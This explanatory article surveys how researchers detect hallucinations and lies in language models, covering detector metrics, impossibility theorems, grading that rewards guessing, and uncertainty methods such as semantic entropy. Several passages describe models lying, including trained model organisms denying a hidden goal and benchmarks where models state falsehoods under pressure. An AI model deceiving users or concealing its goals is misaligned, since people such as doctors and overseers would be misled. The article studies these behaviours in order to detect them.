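# Telling hallucinations and lies from truthful output in language models, and why people still do the final check

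## What counts as a hallucination, a lie and a successful detection

A large language model is a computer program that writes by continuing the text it is given. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents and write software. Some of what the models write is false. The false sentences are usually as grammatical, specific and confident as the true ones, so tone does not help readers tell them apart. Researchers have therefore built detectors, which score how likely an answer is to be false, or to be a lie.

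A hallucination, in the broad sense, is any false or unsupported statement that a model presents without signalling doubt. Lying is more specific, because the model must state something false while believing the contrary at that moment. A model's "belief" here means what researchers infer it holds true from its answers and behaviour across neutral settings, though they disagree about what evidence would show that a model has one.

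### How a model writes an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe, it computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. Suppose there are only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 73% and 27%; at 0.5, they are about 88% and 12%. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

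No step in this loop compares the sentence with the world. The probabilities come from training, in which the model learns what text tends to look like. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this would produce errors even if the training text contained none. Models rarely get spelling and grammar wrong because these follow patterns that recur constantly, but birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered in the requested format each time, giving 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

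### One question, five responses

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" The correct answer is G12C, the mutant form of the protein KRAS that this cancer drug acts on. A model given identical instructions each time may sometimes answer G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutation of the same protein. The table gives four more cases based on the same question.

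| Response | What the reader sees | What lies behind it | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C." | The model learned the fact and states it. | Yes | Yes |
| Honest mistake | "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D." | The training text repeated the error, and the model gives this answer every time. | No | Yes |
| Confabulation | "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D." | The model has no settled answer; another run may give G12C. | No | No belief to compare |
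| Expressed uncertainty | "I am not sure which KRAS mutation it targets." | The model has no settled answer and says so. | Makes no claim about the target | Yes |
| Lie | "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D." | Under neutral questioning the model always answers G12C, but its instructions reward steering doctors away from the drug. | No | No |

Someone who sees only the text can recognise the expressed uncertainty and, with a pharmacology handbook, the true answer. But the honest mistake, the confabulation and the lie are worded identically, so the reader can't tell them apart. The correct sentence is also ambiguous, because a model with no settled answer will sometimes print G12C by luck. Asking the question again would reveal some of these differences, since an arbitrary answer is more likely to change than a learned error.

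Farquhar and colleagues think it unhelpful to put such different mechanisms under one word. They reserve "confabulation" for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* instead defines confabulation by its cause, which is that the model answers without the knowledge to support an answer. The two definitions usually cover the same cases, but a model could lack the knowledge and still make the same wrong guess every time. The second definition counts that case as a confabulation, so an observer using it can't recognise every confabulation by checking whether the answer changes.

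The visible text may not be enough to tell whether a model is lying. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show some behaviour so that researchers can study it. Both denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it, so only that model was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and a reader could not have labelled them without knowing how each model was trained.

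Research on human writing suggests the same. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asked people to argue for statements and recorded whether the writers believed them, so a text counted as deceptive or sincere regardless of whether it was factually correct. Text classifiers that had done well on some older deception datasets performed at roughly chance on these texts. The researchers suspect that the earlier successes came from quirks in how the older data was collected. Because people wrote the texts, this is only indirect evidence about models, but it is a reason for caution about any detector said to recognise lies by their style.

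### Accuracy, honesty and faithfulness

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy by comparing a model's belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing its statement with its belief. Each of the test's 1,500 examples is built on a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers first put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false about the proposition. They then ask about it neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the neutral answers disagree, the researchers record that the model has no belief. A definite statement under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, but an evasive reply does not.

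Accuracy and honesty scores can move in opposite directions. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Still, they show why a high score on a factual quiz is poor evidence of honesty. Ren and colleagues complain that developers often present such scores as evidence of honesty anyway.

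A model can also be dishonest and still say something true, if it tries to mislead but has a mistaken belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues call any statement that the model believes to be false a "knowing falsehood", so they count this case, but a definition of lying that requires the statement to be false leaves it out. Such cases are probably rare, but they matter for labelling because checking answers against a key cannot identify them.

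Authors also disagree about whether a lie requires intent. Ren and colleagues require that the speaker intend the listener to accept the statement as true. They write scenarios, such as press statements and grant proposals, in which a false claim would plausibly mislead somebody, rather than checking intent in each response. Hollinsworth and colleagues drop the condition to avoid the philosophical uncertainty about intent. The condition matters when a model writes a villain's speech for a play, because the model may state things it holds to be false without deceiving anyone, and a detector of knowing falsehoods might flag the speech. Neither definition covers a misleading selection of true statements.

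*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the input. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the regulator rejected it. That summary is both unfaithful and false. If the article had been wrong, a faithful summary would have repeated its error, and a summary that contradicted it might have been true.

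Other papers classify hallucinations differently. Kalai and colleagues use "intrinsic" for hallucinations that contradict the prompt and "extrinsic" for those that contradict the training data or external reality. Their intrinsic example is a request to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", to which DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word in the prompt contains only one. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, counts a statement as a factual hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it, even when it is correct. That rule makes the lucky "G12C" a hallucination, whereas the definition used by Farquhar and colleagues excludes it because it is correct. Two published hallucination rates may therefore rest on different definitions, which are worth checking before comparing the rates.

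### Scoring a detector

To score a detector, researchers need answers whose status they already know. These labels are the ground truth. Suppose a model has given 1,000 answers, of which 100 are false, and a detector flags some of them:

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| True answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of bad answers that the detector catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad answers caught (80%) and the share of good answers passed (90%), which is 85%. Plain accuracy would mislead here because a detector that flagged nothing would score 90%, though its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

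Precision is the share of flagged answers that are bad. The detector flagged 170 answers, and 80 of them were bad, so its precision is 47%. A person who checked every flagged answer would find nothing wrong with more than half of them. Precision depends heavily on how common bad answers are.

All of these figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector raises a flag. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that the detector scores a random bad answer above a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two false answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each false answer with each true one gives six pairs, and the false answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

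A detector with a high AUROC can still be wrong about most of the statements it flags. Hollinsworth and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.995 for their detector on the two models that denied a hidden goal, with a recall of 94% and a false positive rate of 3% at the threshold they used. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 denials were lies, the detector would catch 94 lies and wrongly flag 297 honest denials, for a precision of 24%.

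Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration is separate from ranking. In the example above, a system that assigned 90% confidence to every answer would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because it would never rank one answer above another. A system that gave 51% to every true answer and 50% to every false one would rank them perfectly but be poorly calibrated.

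### What a detector can see

Detectors also differ in the information they can use. At a minimum, they have the model's text, which every user gets. A text-only detector can still ask the question again or look up the claim. Farquhar and colleagues designed a version of their method that needs only repeated answers, because GPT-4's probabilities were not available when they ran their experiments. Text may also include visible reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before answering, but companies often withhold it. Anthropic's native interface for its Claude models can return a summary of the reasoning, according to the company's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

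With more access, a detector can use the probabilities the model computed for its tokens. Interfaces usually supply these as logarithms ("logprobs"), and only for the few most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues checked OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned logprobs. These included endpoints for xAI's models, several OpenAI models such as the GPT-4.1 series, and open-weight families such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek.

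Developers now cannot get log probabilities from several leading models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for them unless reasoning is switched off, and it cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores such requests. The evidence for Google's models is weaker. A developer's forum post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash do not return log probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

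The fullest access is to hidden states, the lists of numbers by which a model represents each token at each layer. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property such as falsehood from these numbers, needs this access. The company that runs a closed model has it, and so does anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight model, whose parameters are public. This is why Hollinsworth and colleagues could build their probes on models such as Qwen3.5. A hospital or law firm that rents a closed model over the internet usually has to rely on the text, plus token probabilities if the provider offers them.

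### Two separate questions

Someone using a detector might want to know whether a statement is false and whether the model knows that it is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls it dishonesty when a system states what it "believes" to be false, and incompetence when it states a falsehood that it assesses as true. The document calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what the model assesses as true.

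A reader can check in the pharmacology handbook whether "KRAS G12D" is false, and the result would be the same for the honest mistake, the confabulation and the lie. A perfect lie detector would flag only the lie. It would correctly pass the honest mistake, and a doctor who took that to mean the answer was correct would still have the wrong mutation.

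## What mathematical theory says about detecting hallucinations

Whether a perfect hallucination detector is possible, even with unlimited computing power and time, depends on what the detector learns from. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a detector shown only true statements fails for most collections of possible truths, but one also shown false statements labelled as false can always succeed eventually. Adam Kalai, Santosh Vempala and their co-authors have studied the related question of why models produce false statements and why the usual way of grading models encourages it.

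### A game between an adversary and a detector

Karbasi and colleagues treat detection as a game. It starts from a list of all possible statements and a collection of possible worlds, where a world is simply the set of statements that are true in it. The collection may be infinite, as long as its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The game then runs like this:

1. The adversary secretly picks one world, K, as the real one. It also picks G, the set of statements that the language model can produce.
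2. At each step, the adversary shows the detector one statement from K. It chooses the order and may repeat itself, but it must show every true statement eventually.
3. The detector may ask a finite number of questions of the form "Can the model produce this statement?" It can also check whether a statement belongs to any numbered world, but it doesn't know which world is K.
4. The detector guesses whether G contains anything false.

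The detector succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some step onwards, which is called detection "in the limit". It gets no feedback on whether a guess was right, and it doesn't have to identify the step after which it makes no more mistakes.

The paper illustrates the game with whole numbers in place of statements. World 1 contains the multiples of 1, world 2 the multiples of 2, and so on. Suppose K is world 2, the even numbers. A model that produces the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, because they are all even, but a model that produces the multiples of 3 does, because some of them, such as 3, 9 and 15, are odd.

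A detector can succeed on this collection. Karbasi and colleagues state otherwise, but this slip does not affect the paper's theorems. The detector can use the smallest number shown so far as its guess for the world. If the adversary shows 12, 8, 20 and 2, the guesses are worlds 12, 8, 8 and 2. In world 2, the adversary must eventually show 2 and can never show anything smaller, so the guess stays right once 2 appears. The detector also tests the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in turn. It finds that the second model produces 3, which is not in world 2, and correctly reports a hallucination.

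Another collection of worlds defeats every detector. It contains a world with all positive whole numbers and, for each number, a world that lacks only that number. (*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) uses similar sets of integers.) A model that can produce every number hallucinates in every world except the complete one.

The adversary starts by showing 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, holding back 5. The detector must eventually report a hallucination, or it would be wrong forever in the world that lacks 5. When it does, the adversary shows 5 and holds back the smallest number not yet shown. The adversary repeats this switch each time the detector reports another hallucination. If the detector ever stops reporting hallucinations, the held-back number is missing from the real world, and the detector is wrong from then on. If it never stops, every number eventually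 appears, so the real world is the complete one and the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms. From true examples alone, the detector cannot distinguish a false statement from a true one it hasn't seen yet.

### Why detection is as hard as identification

The paper's main theorem is that a detector can succeed on a collection exactly when a learner could identify K from true statements alone. The mathematician Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 when this is possible. Every world must contain a finite "tell-tale", a set of statements that no smaller world inside it contains in full. For the multiples of 6, the number 6 is enough, because any world in that collection that contains 6 contains all its multiples. The world of all whole numbers has no tell-tale in the second collection, because any finite set of numbers also fits into a world that lacks some other number. Few collections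 meet Angluin's condition, so Karbasi and colleagues regard their theorem as largely negative.

One half of the proof turns an identifier into a detector. At step t, the detector checks the first t statements on the master list against the identifier's current guess at K. If the model can produce one that is outside that guess, the detector reports a hallucination. Once the identifier has settled on K, a truthful model always passes, and an untruthful model fails as soon as the detector reaches the first false statement on the list that the model can produce.

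The other half turns a detector into an identifier. The identifier discards any numbered world that lacks a statement the adversary has shown. This eventually removes every wrong world except those that contain all of K and something extra, because no true statement can contradict them. So the identifier also runs the detector on each remaining world, as if that world were a language model's output. The detector eventually reports a hallucination for any world with statements outside K, while K itself passes. The identifier picks the lowest-numbered world that survives both tests. Only finitely many worlds come before K on the list, so after some finite time they have all failed, and the identifier settles on K.

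In this framework, writing true statements is easier than checking whether a model writes only true ones. Karbasi and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan that, for every such collection of infinite worlds, an algorithm can eventually produce only new, true statements. It can do so by restricting what it produces, but this can leave out some true statements. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) showed that for most collections, no model in a large class, which includes models that predict the next token, can both avoid false statements and cover all the unseen true ones.

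### What labelled errors change

Karbasi and colleagues then change the game so that the adversary shows every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. This makes detection possible for every collection. The detector checks whether the model can produce any of the statements labelled false so far, and reports a hallucination if it can. In the example with the missing 5, the adversary eventually shows 5 with the label "false". The model can produce 5, so the detector reports a hallucination from then on. This detector may miss errors for a long time, but it never raises a false alarm, because a truthful model can't produce any statement labelled false. Kalavasis and colleagues found that labelled errors also remove the conflict between truthfulness and coverage.

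This means that true text alone, in any amount, is a poor basis for a detector. Somebody has to supply examples of errors and label them correctly, as researchers do when they train probes on a model's hidden states. The positive theorem is weaker than it may sound, because its detector learns no general pattern of falsehood. It only compares the model's output with a growing list of known errors, which must eventually include every false statement. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a useful detector would need and whether the result holds when some labels are wrong. They see the theorem as support for training models on human feedback. That seems reasonable as an analogy, but such feedback often consists of preferences between answers, and the paper leaves feedback other than explicit labels to future work.

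The impossibility result also depends on the rules of the game, in which the truths never change, there are no prompts, the examples contain no mistakes and computing power is unlimited. Karbasi and colleagues argue that real detection is harder than this, so a negative result should carry over to it. Their argument is convincing for noisy examples and limited computing power, but less so for access to information, because the detector in the game can't search the web, consult an expert or look at the model's token probabilities and hidden states. With a complete and accurate reference work, it could look up each statement, which amounts to having the labels.

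The game also tests the model as a whole, whereas most users want to know about one answer. A model that can produce a single false statement counts as hallucinating, even if it almost never produces one. The paper suggests studying a looser version, in which the detector reports a problem only if the density of false statements exceeds some threshold. For one fixed statement, detection in the limit is trivial, because the detector can call the statement false until it turns up among the true examples. That rule is eventually right for every statement and every collection, but useless in practice, because it flags every truth that hasn't turned up yet. So a guarantee that holds only in the limit may be of little use to someone who needs an answer today. Impossibility in the limit also does not rule out a detector that is right 90% of the time.

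### Why training produces false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) and a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues study language models rather than hallucination detectors. The 2025 paper connects generation to detection by proving that, for a calibrated model, producing valid text is at least as hard as judging whether text is valid.

Its authors imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test consists of valid statements, in the proportions in which they occur in the source of the training text. The other half consists of plausible errors picked at random. Let |V| be the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a judge by accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. If the source contains no errors, then:

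error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of the test that it misclassifies. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total frequency of those statements in the source.

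The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. When the judge accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. If the judge rejects valid statements that make up a share s of the source, they make up s/2 of the test. The model gives everything the judge rejects a total probability within δ of s. Valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| of that total, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must come from errors. Adding the two cases gives the formula.

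Suppose the model has to state the birthday of someone who is missing from its training text. One date is correct and 364 are wrong. Because the model has no information about the birthday, it gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the correct date, but that date makes up half the test. The misclassification rate is therefore 50%, δ is zero, and the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

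Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to make δ small. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling all of those probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training should make such a simple correction.

### Facts that appear only once

To turn this into a prediction, Kalai and Vempala estimated how many facts a model has never seen, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 200 of 1,000 birthday notices are about people mentioned only once, about 20% of further notices should be about people missing from the sample. About the same share of a calibrated model's birthday statements concern people it has never read about, and nearly all of those statements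 are wrong.

In the 2025 version, which allows for prompts and for "I don't know", the bound holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training examples that contain a fact seen only once, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The correction terms can be large. If s is 20%, each question has 364 possible wrong dates, and the model is perfectly calibrated, the minimum error rate is 18% with 100 million training examples and about 8% with one million. With 10,000, the bound is negative and so gives no information. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about s, so the theory does not require an error rate much above s.

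The result applies only to arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Kalai and Vempala's example is a post about what somebody had for lunch, where and why. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it describes. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but the theory doesn't explain them, because references to published articles usually appear many times. One possible cause is limited model capacity. Kalai and colleagues give an extreme example of a poor model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. After "out of", it can't use an earlier "she" or "he" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time when "she" and "he" are equally common.

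### Are hallucinations inevitable?

The title of the 2023 paper "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" suggests that hallucinations are inevitable, but Kalai and Vempala warn against that reading. Their bound applies to calibrated models, and developers train chatbots further after pretraining. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. When δ, the measure of miscalibration, is large, the bound no longer implies any errors. For example, if the source gives a birthday 80% of the time and otherwise says "I don't know", a model that always says "I don't know" has a δ of 0.8 and makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues also point out that a program with a question-and-answer database, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. So nobody can use these theorems to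 calculate how often a particular chatbot must hallucinate. The singleton estimate, which is based on the share of facts that appear only once in the training text, also fails for facts that a model can look up, since the training text is then not its only source.

Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, which argues that hallucination is inevitable because of limits on what any program can compute. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could escape the 2023 result by being badly calibrated. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements that are absent from its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because the training data contains no errors. They proved that a model that innovates will also, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

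Das and Srivastava also addressed a weakness in Kalai and Vempala's basic bound. One of its correction terms grows with the size of the training set, so the bound gives no information when the set is large enough. Kalai and Vempala could remove that term only by making an extra assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts. Das and Srivastava's bounds don't need that assumption, and they imply that more training data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that innovates.

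These results still rest on the 2023 framework's strong assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That is roughly right for what strangers ate for lunch but wrong for arithmetic, where a model can work out a sum it has never seen. The framework also treats whatever the source could contain as a fact. If the source is Wikipedia, a true sentence that never appears there counts as a hallucination. A model can still avoid innovating by repeating what it has read or, if the phrase is in its training data, by saying "I don't know". The 2026 result is therefore compatible with Kalai and colleagues' position that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain.

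### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models don't abstain more often because of how developers test them. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below an answer with false details.

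They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when p is greater than t, and abstaining scores 0. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. The table shows the expected score from answering.

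| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A model that is 60% sure should answer when the required confidence is below 60% and abstain when it is above. Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers. The new proposal is to state the penalty in the prompt and use it in mainstream benchmarks, since developers can easily ignore a separate hallucination test.

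Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple remedy for hallucination in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark. Under ordinary grading, the remedy reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer seeking a high score would reject it. When the prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the remedy improved the score at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9 points). With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering.

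This is good evidence that the grading rule changes which system looks best, but weaker evidence that changing the rule would reduce hallucinations, because the researchers did not train any models under the new rule. Researchers would have to measure separately how often newer models guess. The new rule also needs an answer key, so developers can apply it only to questions whose correct answers are already known.

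## Experiments with uncertainty: probabilities, repeated answers and stated confidence

Someone who asks a model a new question usually has no answer key. Researchers therefore use the model's uncertainty as a sign of error, assuming that a model with no settled answer is more likely to be wrong. They estimate it from the token probabilities, from how much the answer changes when they repeat the question, or by asking the model how sure it is. These methods find many errors, but they measure the model's uncertainty rather than whether its answer is correct.

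### Token probabilities

The simplest measure multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. For a question x and an answer y with T tokens:

P(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_(T−1))

Each factor is the probability the model gave to a token after reading the question and the earlier tokens. Long answers get low products even when the model is sure of them, because nearly every factor is below 1. Researchers often correct for this by taking the T-th root, P(y | x)^(1/T), which they call length normalisation. Perplexity is the inverse of that number:

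perplexity = P(y | x)^(−1/T)

Suppose a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and a six-token answer has 0.8 for every token. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.36 for the short answer and 0.26 for the long one, so the short answer looks more reliable. Normalising for length reverses the ranking, giving 0.71 for the short answer and 0.80 for the long one (perplexities of 1.41 and 1.25). Farquhar and colleagues normalise for length because it has had some success in practice, but note that it has little theoretical justification.

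An average can hide a single doubtful token, such as the year in an otherwise routine sentence. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) therefore also scored each sentence by its least likely token. It measured the entropy at each position too, −Σ p(w) log p(w), summed over the possible next words w. Entropy is low when one word is much more likely than the rest and high when many are about equally likely. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability, but after "John Smith is a" it has little basis for ranking one profession above another.

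All these measures mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. When asked for the capital of France, a model may put almost all its probability on answers that name Paris but still divide it among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

### Repeated answers

Manakul and colleagues proposed SelfCheckGPT, a method that needs only the model's text. They had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and then write each passage another 20 times at a higher temperature. A language model judged whether each new version supported each sentence in the original. A sentence's score was the average of these judgments, with "yes" counted as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. Fifteen "no" judgments and five "yes" judgments would give a score of 0.75.

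Human annotators found that 73% of the 1,908 sentences were at least partly false. The researchers scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly its average precision over all thresholds. Flagging sentences at random would score 73 out of 100 on this test. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, compared with 87.5 for the probability of the least likely token and 83.2 for the average token probability. Because GPT-3 got so much wrong, these figures are a poor guide to how SelfCheckGPT would perform on a current model.

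Semantic entropy applies the same idea to short answers, and measures how widely they spread over different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. They used ten answers at a temperature of 1, plus one at 0.1 to serve as the answer they graded.
2. Compare each answer with one member of every existing group. If each of the two answers entails the other, given the question, they belong together. An answer that matches no group starts a new one.
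3. Estimate the probability of each group by adding up the probabilities of its answers and rescaling so that the groups total 1. A "discrete" version, for models that don't supply probabilities, uses the share of answers in each group.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups, where p(c) is the probability of group c:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Suppose a model answers the question about sotorasib ten times, with five answers of G12C, three of G12D and two of G12V, another KRAS mutation. The discrete version gives:

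SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit for natural logarithms. Papers that use base 2 would report the same result as 1.49 bits. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

If all ten answers are instead G12D, which is wrong, there is one group with a probability of 1, and since ln 1 is 0, the semantic entropy is 0. It would also be 0 if all ten answers were G12C, so the score cannot distinguish a consistently wrong answer from a consistently correct one. The score also applies to the question rather than to each answer, so in the earlier example of mixed answers, a doctor who received the correct G12C would see the same warning as one who received G12D.

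The grouping step can also fail. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and the model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Their method put these in separate groups and reported a confabulation, although the answers agreed. Questions with several correct answers cause a similar problem.

Their main experiment, published in 2024, used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and school mathematics. They withheld the background passages supplied with some questions because the models made too few errors with them. Across six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states. The researchers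 tested for every wrong answer, including learned errors that semantic entropy isn't designed to find, so its score probably understates how well the method finds confabulations.

They also adapted the method to longer text by having GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracting 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They used questions because comparing whole biographies could make different choices of facts look like disagreement. The discrete version again had a higher AUROC than asking the model directly whether each claim was true.

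### Asking the model how sure it is

The most direct method is to ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that this percentage can be badly calibrated when the token probabilities are well calibrated, and vice versa.

Another method asks the model whether its answer is true, but reads the probability of the reply instead of the reply itself. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced it in 2022 under the name P(True), and in the 2024 semantic entropy study it had an average AUROC of 0.698. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use a simple version in which the model answers a question and then has to reply "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the answer is correct:

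confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

For open-ended tasks, Xie and colleagues calculated confidence by dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" has 0.20, the confidence is 75%. For classification, they used the probability of the chosen label. Over seven tasks, five open-weight models had average AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81. Calibration was poorer, with an expected calibration error of 11 to 26 percentage points. To calculate this error, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group.

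This method needs token probabilities, which several leading models no longer provide, so their users have only the percentage the model states. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports such percentages for models from six laboratories. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was nearly calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence it needed was buried. Across all six laboratories, the models gave 167 wrong answers in the buried condition, 120 of them with stated confidence above 80%. A person who checked only the answers with stated confidence below 50% would have caught 15 of the 167 errors, or 9%.

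*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, since a wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81 and a right one adds 0.01. Several models were reasonably accurate but did worse than a calibrated random guesser would have. Two models beat the human tester. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

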